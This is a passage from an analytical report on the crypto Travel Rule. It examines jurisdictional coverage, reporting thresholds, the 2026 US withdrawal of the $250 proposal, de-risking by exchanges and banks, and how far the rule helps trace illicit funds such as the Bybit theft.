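These figures give a tiny island's exchanges the same weight as those of the United States. Weighting countries by the value of their transfers would better show how much money the rule covers, and would probably raise the figure. The 69 jurisdictions in FATF's table are its members and others with large crypto markets or many users. In the press release for the report, FATF (2026) put their share of the global crypto market at about 97%. Six of them ban crypto firms, and 55 of the other 63 (87%) have passed the Travel Rule. Squaring that share gives coverage of about 76% of pairs, compared with 70% for the whole survey.

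That calculation still gives all 63 countries equal weight. FATF does not publish each country's share of transfers, so the result depends on how much business goes through the eight without a law. Four of these (Kenya, Panama, Russia and Thailand) have one in progress, and the other four are Argentina, Cambodia, Colombia and Vietnam. If the eight together accounted for 5% of the business, the law would bind both firms in about 90% of transfers. If they accounted for 20%, it would bind both in 64%.

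Transfers between exchanges in the same country are common, and the same law applies to both ends, so actual coverage is higher than it would be if exchanges were paired at random. For criminals, coverage is likely to be lower than random pairing would give, because a launderer needs only one exchange that doesn't apply the rule and has every reason to look for it. A high share by volume may therefore mostly reflect ordinary customers and be weak evidence that the rule covers the transfers it is meant to catch.

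An exchange's location is also hard to determine. FATF's table lists the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, the Seychelles and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines as having passed the Travel Rule. If a large exchange incorporates in one of them and serves customers worldwide, whether its transfers are covered in practice depends on a small supervisor far from most of those customers. The British Virgin Islands reported that it had inspected crypto firms or planned to, but had taken no enforcement or other supervisory action against any.

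FATF's standards require a country to license firms that incorporate or are based there. Of 114 countries with licensing or registration rules, 50 cover only these firms, while 39 also require a licence from certain offshore firms, such as those that market to their residents. Covering offshore firms reduces the sunrise problem, because an exchange cannot escape the rule just by moving its head office. To enforce this requirement, countries have issued public warnings, had apps removed from app stores, restricted firms' access to local banks and brought criminal charges.

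A ban on crypto firms can also leave a country's residents using offshore firms that its own supervisors have no power over. Some offshore exchanges solicit customers in restricted countries and advise them to hide their location with a VPN (software that makes a user appear to be somewhere else). China, Egypt and Saudi Arabia prohibit crypto firms, but they appear in the table because they are FATF members or because their residents trade or own a lot of crypto.

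### Different thresholds

Even if every country adopted the rule, firms would still disagree about which transfers it covers, because thresholds differ. FATF lets countries set a threshold of 1,000 dollars or euros, below which firms only need to exchange names and wallet addresses and don't normally have to verify them. The US threshold is $3,000, and the EU has no minimum for transfers between crypto firms.

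| Transfer between two crypto firms | FATF's minimum standard | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | Names and wallet addresses, unverified | No message required | Full details |
| $2,000 | Full details | No message required | Full details |
| $5,000 | Full details | Message required | Full details |

The United States and Germany both count as having passed the rule, and supervisors in both have acted against crypto firms. Yet an exchange in New York may lawfully send $2,000 to one in Frankfurt without including any names, even though the Frankfurt exchange needs them. The Frankfurt exchange is then in the same position as Maria's exchange when tokens arrive from Buenos Aires. This gap will remain even after every country adopts the rule, unless countries agree on the amount at which it applies or the firm with the looser law follows the stricter one anyway.

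A lower threshold also makes it harder for customers to avoid the rule by splitting their payments. Someone could move $9,000 out of a US exchange without triggering a message by making four transfers of $2,250. With a $250 threshold, they would need at least 37 transfers, which would be much easier to notice. But firms would have to collect and send information about far more ordinary payments.

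Some countries have been moving towards the EU's position, while the United States has moved away from it. South Korea, for example, began in 2022 with a threshold of one million won, roughly $700, and its Financial Services Commission announced in late 2025 that it would extend the rule to smaller transfers.

### The US withdrawal of November 2026

The 2020 proposals from FinCEN and the Federal Reserve Board would have lowered the US threshold for transfers that begin or end abroad to $250, well below FATF's, while keeping the domestic threshold at $3,000. FinCEN reasoned that criminals were increasingly moving money in small amounts.

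The proposals remained pending for six years. FinCEN announced on 6 November 2026 that the agencies were dropping them, and the withdrawal took effect three days later as Federal Register document 2026-22809. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that the agencies had received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them based on form letters. Some commenters argued that a lower threshold would burden small institutions, hinder remittances and push customers towards channels with less oversight. A faces this last problem when it refuses Maria's transfer and she moves the money to her own wallet.

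Other commenters wanted to raise the $3,000 threshold because it dates from 1995 and has not kept pace with inflation. The equivalent today would be more than $6,000. The rule has therefore become stricter in real terms without being amended, although its threshold is still three times FATF's.

Coin Center, a crypto policy group, objected in 2020 that a $250 threshold would bring many ordinary people's everyday transactions under surveillance and that the agencies had not seriously weighed the harm to privacy, according to 品傳媒's *美國FinCEN與聯準會撤回加密貨幣旅行規則提案 250美元門檻喊卡* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. FinCEN gave different reasons for withdrawing the proposal, saying that time had passed, that crypto markets and the law had changed, and that more public comment would help. Any similar change now has to begin with a new proposal.

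The withdrawal did not exempt crypto firms from the Recordkeeping and Travel Rules. The proposals would also have made it explicit in the regulations that the rules cover crypto, but the agencies had presented that wording as a clarification of existing duties, which rest on FinCEN's interpretations of the older rules. The summary of Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* could suggest otherwise, because it describes the change as a plan to "apply the requirements to cryptocurrency". The law firm Sidley explains that many stablecoin issuers already count as money transmitters under FinCEN's interpretations and so have to follow both rules.

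A US crypto firm must still pass on a customer's details when it transfers $3,000 or more to another financial firm, at home or abroad, but the regulations do not state that duty explicitly. It rests on an interpretation, which is a weaker basis than a regulation because an agency can revise it without a formal rulemaking and a firm can argue in court that it goes beyond the regulation's text. Stablecoin issuers may soon have a firmer basis for their duties, because FinCEN has proposed a separate category for licensed issuers under the Bank Secrecy Act. Their duties would then differ somewhat from those of money transmitters.

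The agencies' decision fits a wider retreat from the proposals of 2020. A month earlier, FinCEN (2026) had withdrawn a proposal on transfers to unhosted wallets, citing the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda. But FinCEN still acts against individual exchanges. 品傳媒 reports that it cut the crypto exchange MEXC off from the US financial system on the day it announced the November withdrawal.

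## Who lost access when firms tried to comply?

When an exchange cannot tell who is at the other end of a transfer, refusing it is often cheaper than checking and safer with the regulator. The customer loses out even if nothing was wrong with the transfer. Regulators call it de-risking when a firm turns away a whole class of customers or other firms instead of managing the risk that each one poses.

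### Why refusing is cheaper

Suppose exchange A earns $40 a year from an average customer, and some customers want to pay into other people's unhosted wallets. (These figures are invented.) Checking the recipients costs A $15 per customer per year in software and staff time. The checks will miss some criminals, and A expects that each year one customer in 20,000 will lead to a case costing $1 million in penalties and legal fees, which adds $50 per customer. Allowing these transfers therefore costs A $65 per customer, more than the $40 it earns.

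A doesn't have to close the account, though. It can refuse only these transfers, and then it loses money only if the customer leaves. If one in ten leaves, refusal costs A an average of $4 per customer. So A gains by allowing the transfers only if

c + pF < sR

where c is the cost of the checks, p the chance of a penalty, F its size, s the share of customers who would leave and R the revenue from each. Here the left side is $65 and the right side $4. Even free checks wouldn't change A's decision, because the expected penalty alone is $50. But if a trader brings in $1,000 a year and has an even chance of leaving, the right side is $500, and A will pay for the checks. Small customers are the ones who lose the service.

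Some checks cost the same however many customers benefit. If a firm spends $20,000 a year on vetting a foreign exchange, that comes to $2 per customer if 10,000 customers send money there, but $400 if only 50 do. The European Union's regulation on crypto transfers imposes this kind of cost. Its preamble treats a continuing relationship with a crypto firm outside the EU much like one between a bank and a foreign bank, so the EU firm has to look into the other firm's reputation, controls and supervision. Exchanges in small countries will tend not to be worth the cost of vetting, even if they are honest.

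Official studies broadly support this account of firms' motives. FATF's *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) concluded that profitability was the main driver of de-risking and that anti-money-laundering rules were a related factor. After consulting more than three dozen public and private bodies, the U.S. Treasury (2023) also named profitability as the primary factor.

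Whether these findings clear the rules of most of the blame depends on what counts as profitability. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Treasury used the word broadly, to include the cost of compliance procedures suited to a customer's risk. That cost is c in the formula, and the rules help to set it. FATF likewise found that high compliance costs directly affect profitability in some situations. Both studies also drew on consultations or existing research, so they can show what firms and their customers report but not how many accounts would have stayed open under lighter rules. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) makes that criticism of Treasury's work in its title.

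### Transfers that crypto firms refuse

Crypto firms' notices to customers are the clearest evidence of exclusion caused by the Travel Rule. The EU's rule took effect on 30 December 2024, and the firms it covered set different limits on access.

| Firm | What it refuses | What customers can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (2024) | Withdrawals to exchanges outside the TRUST network | Exchanges in TRUST |
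| Bitpanda's *FAQ* | Transfers to or from other people's unhosted wallets | Their own wallets and other regulated exchanges |
| Kraken's *Updates to Crypto Transfer Procedures for EU and UK Clients* | Transfers to or from other people's unhosted wallets | Their own wallets |
| Revolut's *Why do I need to verify ownership of a sender or receiver?* | Transfers with exchanges that do not follow the rule | Other exchanges, or an unhosted wallet |
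| Coinfinity | Transfers to wallets held by a firm | Their own unhosted wallets |

If Maria uses Bitpanda, she can pay Daniel at his exchange but not at a wallet he controls himself. If she uses Coinfinity, she can't pay him at his exchange. Coinfinity says it deliberately excluded wallets held by firms so that it would never need to exchange customer data. This is lawful and protects privacy, but it means Coinfinity complies with the Travel Rule by avoiding every transfer that would require it to send a customer's name.

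EU law did not require Bitpanda's restriction. According to the preamble, a firm should collect the names of both parties to a transfer with an unhosted wallet, usually from its customer, but does not in principle have to verify the details of the wallet's user. The preamble also contains no instruction to refuse a transfer above €1,000 if the ownership check shows that the wallet belongs to someone else. Bitpanda cites the €1,000 check to explain its policy, but it limits customers to their own wallets for transfers of any size.

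Firms probably refuse these transfers because other people's wallets are harder to check than their customers' own. A customer can easily prove control of a wallet, and Kraken accepts either a one-click declaration or a tiny test payment from it. Daniel has no account with Maria's exchange, so it can't ask him to do the same. It would have to contact a stranger and judge his answers. Ledger Insights' *EU Banking Authority crypto AML rules penalize self hosted wallets, DeFi* says the EU's guidelines treat transfers to unhosted wallets as high risk, which generally leads to questions about a customer's income and wealth. Other policies can work, though. CoinJar's *What is the Travel Rule?* describes the same €1,000 requirement, but the firm asks customers whether they are paying themselves or somebody else and then collects the other person's details.

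Gemini's policy comes from the lack of links between messaging networks. An exchange can hold an EU licence and follow the rule through another network but still be cut off from Gemini. The notice also warns that Gemini may freeze or restrict customers who try to receive funds from such exchanges. Many exchanges were also not ready for the rule, and Notabene (2025) found that 71% of EU crypto firms had missed the December deadline.

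Gemini also ended withdrawals by API, the interface that lets a customer's own program send instructions to an exchange. It said that it could not obtain the names of senders and recipients that way. Coinbase's developer documentation lists fields for the recipient's name and wallet type in such requests, so the obstacle was Gemini's system rather than the rule. But some Coinbase customers in Singapore, Hong Kong and the Philippines have to use the mobile app to prove that they own an unhosted wallet.

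Most of these refusals are only an inconvenience for a customer who knows how to use a wallet. Maria can still send the payment through her own wallet if she pays a second network fee. When Revolut rejects a deposit from an exchange that doesn't follow the rule, it likewise tells customers to use an unhosted wallet. The people who lose access are those who can't manage a wallet safely and recipients whose payers won't take the extra step. When Maria uses her own wallet, her exchange also never collects Daniel's name.

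#### What the surveys add

Firms' notices don't show how common each policy is. The best figures come from Notabene's surveys. Veloso (2024), in *66% of VASPs Impose Restrictions on Transactions With Self-Hosted Wallets*, reports the answers of 70 firms between October 2023 and January 2024. A third of them allowed transfers only with customers' own unhosted wallets, and 6% banned transfers with unhosted wallets. Another 27% allowed payments to other people's wallets if the customer gave the recipient's details, and 29% had no restrictions. The 66% in the title therefore includes firms that only required the recipient's details, while 39% refused some or all transfers with unhosted wallets.

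In the same survey, 23% of firms refused all withdrawals when they couldn't send a Travel Rule message to the other firm, up from 8% a year earlier. Another 40% decided case by case, and 19% allowed such withdrawals. Firms were more tolerant of deposits. Only 21% asked for missing information and then returned the money if none came. Veloso explains that most firms didn't do this because so many deposits still arrived without names that strict firms would have had to refuse nearly everything except deposits from unhosted wallets.

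Notabene's next survey, of 91 firms, found that 15.4% blocked withdrawals until they had confirmed the recipient's details, up from 2.9% the year before. The company presented this as a 431% increase. If the earlier figure came from the survey of 70 firms, it represents two firms, and the later one 14. The share returning deposits fell slightly, from 21% to 19.8%. Firms may plausibly have become stricter about withdrawals with the EU rule in force, but the samples are too small to measure the trend precisely, and the vendor that drew them has an interest in the result. Both surveys also count firms rather than customers or transfers, and one large exchange's policy may affect more people than those of 30 small ones.

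When the rule took effect in South Korea in 2022, exchanges there largely cut off access to foreign exchanges and private wallets because most countries had not yet applied the rule, according to Forkast. The exchanges then reopened some routes on their own terms. Upbit allowed transfers to the MetaMask wallet, while Korbit planned to allow them after vetting the user. There is no public count of customers who lost transfers this way, in Korea or elsewhere.

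Firms in the EU have a further reason to drop a partner that doesn't send data. Malta's financial intelligence authority, FIAU (2024), requires firms to notify it of any partner that repeatedly fails to provide the required information. Notabene found that a third of EU firms had set up procedures for such reports. A firm that has reported a partner will find it harder to justify continuing to trade with that partner.

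Other evidence is anecdotal. CryptoSlate's *Crypto transfers are reportedly suffering restrictions in Europe* relays a complaint from Hasu, the strategy lead at the crypto company Flashbots, that Coinbase was blocking European customers' transfers to anyone but themselves. A few such reports can't show whether a block was a general policy or a decision about one account.

### Banks that drop crypto firms

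Crypto firms need bank accounts to take in and pay out ordinary money, so a bank that refuses an exchange an account can cut off all of its customers at once. The main European study is the EBA's *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on ‘de-risking’* (2022). It drew on evidence collected in 2020 and 2021 from national regulators, a public call for input and round tables, and found de-risking across the EU. The causes it named included compliance costs that exceeded profits and banks' lack of expertise in particular business models. Shearman & Sterling's *European Banking Authority Publishes Opinion on Detrimental Impact* reports signs that fintech firms handling virtual currencies were particularly affected.

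People who have lost an account are more likely to answer a call for input than people who haven't, so the study can't show how common closures are. The EU's crypto Travel Rule can't have caused the closures reported to the authority, because it was still about three years away at the time. Those closures came from banks' wider duties to check customers and report suspicions, and from their worries about reputation and profit.

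US evidence also suggests that customers lost access for reasons other than the Travel Rule. Treasury's strategy, as Davis Polk describes it, concentrated on smaller money services businesses, non-profit organisations working in risky countries and foreign banks with little business. The later US dispute over "debanking" has been partly about politics. AML Intelligence reports that President Trump and others have claimed that banks turn away people with conservative views, which the banks deny. True or not, that claim has nothing to do with names missing from a payment. PYMNTS's *How Better Payment Details Help Banks Screen Crypto Exposure* (2026) reports a survey in which 41% of US credit union executives cited regulatory permissibility as a barrier to engaging with crypto. That finding does not concern missing names either, and reluctance to enter a business is different from closing a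 customer's account.

In one documented case, the Travel Rule and pressure from a bank together appear to have led an exchange to block some wallets. South Korea requires every exchange to have a partner bank that provides accounts in customers' real names. In January 2022, the exchange Bithumb announced that customers who wanted to use wallets such as MetaMask would have to attend a face-to-face interview. About a week later, it dropped the interviews and blocked the wallets. CoinDesk's *South Korean Crypto Exchange Bithumb Will Block Unregistered Wallets* (2022) cites Korean press reports that Bithumb's partner, NH Nonghyup Bank, had pressured the exchange. Coinone, which used the same bank, introduced a similar measure.

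According to ForkLog's *Bithumb to block withdrawals to unverifiable wallets*, the bank allegedly cited the Travel Rule to justify its demand, two months before the rule took effect in Korea. This account rests on press reports, but it fits Bithumb's incentives well. Bithumb would have lost its whole business without the bank, so even a small chance of that outweighed the fees from customers with private wallets.

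### People without documents or in poorer countries

FATF's 2021 study cites a World Bank estimate that 1.7 billion adults had no basic transaction account. Most of the reasons it lists, such as poverty, the cost of accounts and poor infrastructure, lie outside FATF's rules. The study accepts that badly applied standards can cause exclusion or make it worse. It found that smaller and more isolated economies and conflict zones tended to suffer more from de-risking, but that the data on the extent of the damage were unclear.

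The European Banking Authority found that the customers EU institutions turned away included asylum seekers from high-risk countries. Legal residents have a right to a basic payment account, but only as far as the bank can meet its anti-money-laundering duties, and the law doesn't explain how to reconcile the two. A bank that closes an account must tell the customer why, but the law may forbid this if it would alert someone under suspicion. AML Intelligence reports that the authority later ranked unwarranted de-risking as the third most relevant issue for consumers and found that it mostly affected migrants, refugees, homeless people and those with poor financial histories.

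The Travel Rule adds little to this kind of exclusion, because people without documents usually fail the identity check when opening an account and never get to make a transfer. The revised Recommendation 16 could exclude more people in future, because it requires the sender's institution to verify the sender's address for larger cross-border payments. In its consultation on draft guidance, FATF (2026) asked how feasible it was to verify addresses from reliable and independent sources. It may not be feasible for people who move often or who live where streets have no official names.

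Excluded customers may keep moving money through other channels. The Global NPO Coalition on FATF, a group of non-profit organisations, argues in its *Submission for Phase II of the Unintended Consequences (UIC) Workstream* that de-risking pushes funds into cash couriers and unlicensed money transfer networks, which raises the risk of terrorist financing. FATF's own study accepts that some transactions may move outside the regulated system. Neither document measures how much money does, but these channels, like Maria's detour through her own wallet, leave investigators with a poorer record.

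### Can risk-based treatment and advice to exit coexist?

FATF has replied to these complaints that firms are misapplying its standards. It defines de-risking as cutting off clients "to avoid, rather than manage, risk", and asks firms to judge each case individually. Its draft guidance on Recommendation 16, published for comment in June 2026, includes simplified information requirements, lighter verification, thresholds for small payments and fallback options where the usual details are missing. FATF also asks whether the draft has enough examples for countries with little administrative capacity.

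A month later, in its annual update on crypto, FATF told firms to apply stricter checks to offshore exchanges and to "restrict or exit higher-risk relationships". It also called for closer monitoring of unhosted wallets. The two sets of advice are compatible in principle. A firm that investigates an offshore exchange, finds it posing as a retail customer to hide its clients' trades, and closes its account is managing a risk rather than de-risking.

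A firm has to pay for an investigation before it can tell which relationships deserve to end, and it may never investigate a foreign exchange that serves only 50 of its customers. FATF also admits in its 2021 study that its standards push firms towards strictness. Stricter measures are compulsory where risk is high, whereas simplified ones are optional where risk is low and come with warnings. The countries that most needed the simplified measures were underusing them. FATF also reports that countries with lower capacity are struggling to regulate crypto firms, so a risk rating based on a country's supervision will fall hardest on customers in the places that the inclusion measures are meant to help.

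In 2021, *Good Intentions*, an article from the British security think tank RUSI, predicted that FATF's study would point to reforms FATF would be unwilling to make. The new guidance partly answers that prediction, but FATF states that it does not change anyone's obligations. Guidance can still change a firm's decision if supervisors act on it. In the example of exchange A, suppose simplified checks cost $2 per customer instead of $15. Suppose also that supervisors make clear they won't punish a firm for an honest mistake after a documented check, which cuts the chance of a $1 million case to one in a million. Allowing the transfers now costs A $3 per customer ($2 for the checks and $1 for the risk of a case), against $4 for refusing them. A then has a reason to let Maria pay Daniel, which cheaper checks alone would not have given it.

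Regulators could also discourage refusals. In 2021 the European Commission proposed that firms record why they turned away a prospective customer, so that supervisors could see whether the checks were too strict. A requirement like that would apply to banks that reject exchanges and refugees, but not to an exchange that keeps Maria as a customer and declines to send her money to Daniel's wallet.

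## Did the rule make illicit money easier to trace?

Refusing Maria's payment would be easier to defend if the Travel Rule had helped police catch criminals. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the rule is meant to give law enforcement ready access to basic information about the parties to a transfer. FATF publishes detailed figures on how many countries have adopted the rule, but they don't show how often it has helped anyone identify a suspect.

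### What would count as evidence

A Travel Rule message gives the recipient's exchange the sender's name. Without one, police who start from the recipient's account, like the Argentine investigator looking into Daniel's deposit, have to work out which exchange sent the money and then ask it for the name. The message saves police that request, and it helps most when analytics software can't identify the sending exchange or when that exchange doesn't reply.

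The time saved can be large if the sending exchange is abroad. According to FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Off-shore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026), requests for information linked to offshore exchanges can take months, and in some reported cases up to a year.

Counting the police files that contain a message would exaggerate the benefit. Suppose the police identify 60 of 100 suspects when they have messages, and 50 of 100 similar suspects when they have only blockchain analysis and the exchanges' customer records. The rule has then added ten, even if all 60 files contain a message. (These figures are invented.)

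| Kind of evidence | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | Individual cases, including one in which missing data held up the investigators | A count of suspects identified from a message |
| Suspicious activity reports | Cases that exchanges found through blockchain analysis or customers' behaviour | A count of reports that a message prompted |
| Money frozen or recovered | Totals for particular thefts and freezes | The share that depended on a message |
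| Comparison with blockchain analysis | Descriptions of what the tools can and cannot do | Similar cases investigated with and without messages |

None of the public evidence in the table isolates the rule's effect.

Researchers could get closer to an answer because countries adopted the rule in different years. If police forces recorded how long they took to name the person behind an account, researchers could check whether that time fell faster in countries that had just adopted the rule than in countries that hadn't adopted it. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a government that passes a Travel Rule law may start licensing and inspecting exchanges at about the same time, which would also help investigators.

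### Investigations and suspicious activity reports

The most direct evidence comes from a case where the data was missing. Nigeria's financial intelligence unit (the agency that receives and analyses reports of suspicious transactions) and its partners traced the proceeds of a large fraud to deposit addresses at several global exchanges. FATF reports that they could not identify the senders or recipients, because the transfers came without that information and the foreign exchanges and authorities did not answer requests for it. The investigators would probably have got some names if the exchanges had replied, so the case supports the idea that Travel Rule messages are a useful backup when cooperation fails.

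This doesn't show that the rule would have solved the fraud. FATF also describes a Nigerian investment fraud, possibly the same one, in which the organisers gave each victim a separate wallet address and passed the money through intermediate "funnel" addresses before it reached the exchanges. If the funnel addresses were unhosted wallets, no firm could have sent the last exchange a Travel Rule message.

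The account holder's name is sometimes not enough to trace illicit money. German police investigated a drug dealer who had put his earnings into crypto, which his wife managed. They found that about €800,000 had come from an offshore exchange. The exchange told them to seek legal assistance from one country for the account that had sent the money, and from another for an account in the dealer's brother's name. The first account was in the dealer's mother's name. Somebody had opened it with identity documents from a neighbouring country but used it only from German internet addresses. A Travel Rule message would have contained the mother's name but not the internet addresses that pointed to Germany. The police received the assets about four months after a court ordered their seizure.

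The published suspicious activity reports mostly began with clues other than Travel Rule data. In early 2025, an exchange operating in France noticed a customer sending small, frequent stablecoin payments to one outside wallet. Blockchain analysis linked that wallet directly to addresses under sanctions for financing terrorism, and the exchange reported the customer. In Singapore, a payment company found by similar means that two of its wallets had received $5.9 million and $250,000 from a wallet that had received $200,000 from an address linked to terrorist financing.

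An Indian exchange noticed customers who deposited stablecoins, sold them at once, withdrew rupees and did nothing else. Their internet addresses were in Southeast Asia, and several shared a device. India's financial intelligence unit concluded that they were Indians who worked in scam centres, mainly in Cambodia and Myanmar, and were sending their wages home. The data also revealed the locations of scam compounds that the authorities had not known about.

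FATF doesn't credit a Travel Rule message with helping in any of these three cases. In the French case, the exchange could name the customer because it had already checked their identity. But these cases are only weak evidence against the rule, because FATF collected them for a report on stablecoins and unhosted wallets, where the rule often doesn't apply.

### What blockchain analysis finds without names

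Analysts can follow money through a long series of unhosted wallets. They usually try to trace it to an exit point, such as an exchange where somebody swaps the tokens for ordinary money. The police can then ask that exchange for its customer's name. This method works without Travel Rule messages, but it depends on the exchange checking its customers' identities and cooperating with the police.

Analysts can't see transfers between two customers of the same exchange, because these appear only in the exchange's own books. FATF also warns that blockchain analysis tools struggle to detect sophisticated attempts to hide a trail. Vendors classify addresses differently, so their results are hard to compare, and the licences are expensive. Mao and colleagues likewise report that there is no standard method for scoring the risk of an address and that false positives are a persistent problem.

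If tracing software labels an address "exchange A", the police have a vendor's estimate, while a Travel Rule message from A would give them a customer's name that A has checked against documents. The two sources work best together, although the rule adds less where exchanges answer requests quickly and the software is reliable.

### How much of the Bybit money came back?

In February 2025, hackers working for North Korea stole about $1.46 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit. They spread it over more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets and used bridges, which move value between blockchains, and mixers, which pool many people's crypto to hide who paid whom. In June 2025, FATF reported that only 3.8% of the money had been recovered.

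FATF's figure may refer to money that exchanges had frozen. That April, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 3.84% of the stolen money was frozen, 68.57% was still traceable and 27.59% had "gone dark", according to ForkLog. Freezing stops the thieves from moving the money but doesn't return it to its owner.

In a press release on 8 August 2026, Bybit (2026) said it had recovered about $48.4 million (3.3% of the total) and that about $30.5 million more (2.1%) was frozen at more than 28 exchanges and custodians. Together these make 5.4%, not much more than the 3.84% Zhou gave 16 months earlier. The traceable share seems to have fallen by more than this share rose. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* reports from Bybit's tracking site that more than $868 million could no longer be traced. The article is probably later than Zhou's statement, since he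 put the untraceable share at less than half of that.

In April 2025 investigators could still trace more than two-thirds of the stolen money, but less than 4% was frozen. At that stage, the money was out of reach because the thieves were moving it through wallets and services that would not stop them, not because investigators couldn't follow it.

The Bybit theft is a poor test of the Travel Rule. The money left without a genuine customer order, so the exchange had no sender to name. The rule could have helped only later, if the launderers had sent the money through exchanges that apply it.

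### Did criminals move out of the rule's reach?

In FATF's 2026 survey, 58 of 66 jurisdictions rated direct transfers between unhosted wallets high risk, five rated them medium and three rated them low. These ratings are mostly judgements, because only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collect market data on such transfers to assess the risk. FATF has tried to measure the transfers, but companies' data differed too much to produce a definitive figure.

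A high rating also doesn't show that the rule caused anyone to switch to these transfers, since people could already make them before FATF applied the rule to crypto in 2019. Showing displacement would require data on transfers in each country from before and after its law took effect.

FATF describes how criminals exploit the gap by passing stablecoins through several unhosted wallets, so that the money ends up many steps away from any exchange that follows the rule. An exchange can collect details of the first transfer, but no firm is responsible for reporting suspicious transfers between unhosted wallets after that.

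The blockchain analytics company Chainalysis estimates that illicit crypto transactions came to $154 billion in 2025, and that stablecoins made up 84% of this, or about $129 billion. Stablecoins accounted for about 30% of all transaction volume on blockchains that year. FATF explains that criminals like stablecoins for many of the reasons other people do, since their price is stable, they are easy to trade and they cross borders quickly. These advantages can explain the shift from Bitcoin even if criminals weren't trying to avoid the Travel Rule, and those who switched often ended up with tokens that an issuer could freeze.

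#### Offshore exchanges

TRM Labs told FATF that, on preliminary evidence, offshore exchanges may have much more contact with illicit money than regulated local ones. The rule may have driven criminals offshore, or they may have preferred lax exchanges all along.

There is better evidence of customers moving in response to a tax. In 2022, India introduced a tax on income from crypto and a 1% tax on transfers, which the exchange typically had to deduct. According to FATF, analyses by regulated firms indicate that a significant share of trading then moved to unregistered offshore exchanges. Those firms had lost business, so they had a reason to emphasise the problem. A tax also takes money from every trader, whereas a name requirement mostly takes up an honest customer's time. The Indian case therefore shows that customers can move offshore fairly easily, but not how many would do so because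 of the Travel Rule.

The evidence is clearer that people hiding money adjust to identity checks. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, used to let some customers trade without identifying themselves if they stayed within a two-bitcoin limit. BestMixer, an illicit mixing service, made thousands of transactions on Binance of between 1.9 and 2 bitcoin, probably to stay within that limit.

Criminals also benefit when exchanges make it unclear which company holds a customer's records. When French investigators asked an exchange in France about certain customers, it replied that they belonged to other branches of its global group. Some of these branches were in countries with little or no crypto regulation. Spanish exchanges gave similar answers, but the "branch" turned out to be an outside company that only processed data and disputed the investigators' right to ask. In such cases a Travel Rule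 message could help investigators, because the firm at the other end of the transfer would have its own copy of the customer's details.

### The stablecoin designed to resist freezing

Issuers freeze stablecoins by adding an address to a "deny-list" in the token's smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The address can then no longer send or receive the token. Issuers usually do this after a request from the police or a new entry on a sanctions list, so the money may already have moved. Freezing can also fail if people use a "wrapped" copy of the token on another blockchain.

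A stricter design is the "allow-list", under which only approved addresses can use the token. FATF reports that a Swiss financial institution plans to issue a Swiss franc stablecoin with an allow-list, and that banks and crypto firms would verify the owners of unhosted wallets. It also warns that allow-lists may drive away people who, for privacy reasons, don't want to be identified.

Criminals have responded to wallet freezes. Huione Group is a Cambodia-based financial conglomerate that authorities say laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million from North Korean hacks. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, Huione launched its own dollar-pegged stablecoin and advertised it as immune to freezing and beyond the reach of traditional regulators. It issued the token on several public blockchains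 and on its own blockchain, which made the money harder to follow.

FATF sees a direct causal link between the freeze and the new token, and Huione's marketing of the token supports this view. But FATF doesn't say how much illicit money moved into it. A launderer can easily create a token, but other people have to accept it and trust the launderer to pay them back.

FATF suggests that Iran may react in a similar way. In mid-2025, USDT, the stablecoin issued by Tether, was frozen at addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Sanctioned Iranian groups may now move to stablecoins such as DAI, which has no freeze function.

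Both examples are reactions to freezing rather than to the Travel Rule. The issuer that froze the Huione money needed to know which address to block, but it didn't need an exchange to send it a name.

### Why displacement doesn't make the rule useless

Criminals pay to avoid regulated exchanges. As an invented example, suppose a launderer has $100,000 in stablecoins. Before the rule, an exchange charges 0.5% and has a 5% chance of freezing the money, so the launderer can expect to keep about $94,500. If the rule raises the chance of a freeze to 30%, the expected amount falls to about $69,700. An unlicensed broker charges 15% and carries a 5% risk of theft or seizure, so the launderer can expect to keep about $80,800.

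| Route | Fee | Chance of losing the money | Expected amount kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange before the rule | 0.5% | 5% | $94,525 |
| Exchange under the rule | 0.5% | 30% | $69,650 |
| Unlicensed broker | 15% | 5% | $80,750 |

The rule costs the launderer nearly $14,000 by pushing him to the broker, and some crimes are no longer worth committing at that price. A survey would still record complete displacement. FATF's list of warning signs includes customers who accept unusually high fees to turn stablecoins into ordinary money, which is consistent with launderers paying more to avoid the rule.

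The police would have had a better chance of identifying the launderer at the exchange than at the broker, so the rule could reduce laundering while making the remaining illicit money harder to trace.

Criminals usually still need to cash out, and some return to regulated firms to do it. In a Canadian case, a drug network was suspected of buying the cryptocurrency ether at a regulated exchange and swapping it for stablecoins on services that made no identity checks. It then moved the stablecoins through a shell company's wallets and cashed out partly through brokers and partly through regulated exchanges. Intelligence from Canada's financial intelligence unit helped the police trace the proceeds. In India, scammers moved money through offshore exchanges to registered Indian ones, which noticed the unusual deposits and reported them.

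Displacement can also concentrate criminals in a few services, which gives the police an obvious target. ForkLog lists the exchange eXch and Cryptomixer among the services that the Bybit hackers used. Bybit says that German authorities dismantled eXch after the theft, and that German and Swiss authorities later disrupted Cryptomixer.

This argument gets weaker if criminals can spend stablecoins directly. North Korean entities have used USDT in deals for military equipment and for raw materials such as copper, which goes into munitions. If the seller can also spend the tokens, nobody has to use an exchange. FATF says there is too little data to tell how widely people buy goods directly with stablecoins.

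### The cost to privacy

The Travel Rule requires firms to share the details of honest customers as well as criminals. If Maria sends money to customers of ten other exchanges, eleven firms end up with her name. Suppose each firm has a 2% chance of a data breach in a given year (again, an invented figure) and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them leaks her details is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%, compared with 2% if only her own exchange had them. The real risk depends on how well each firm protects its data, which Maria can't control.

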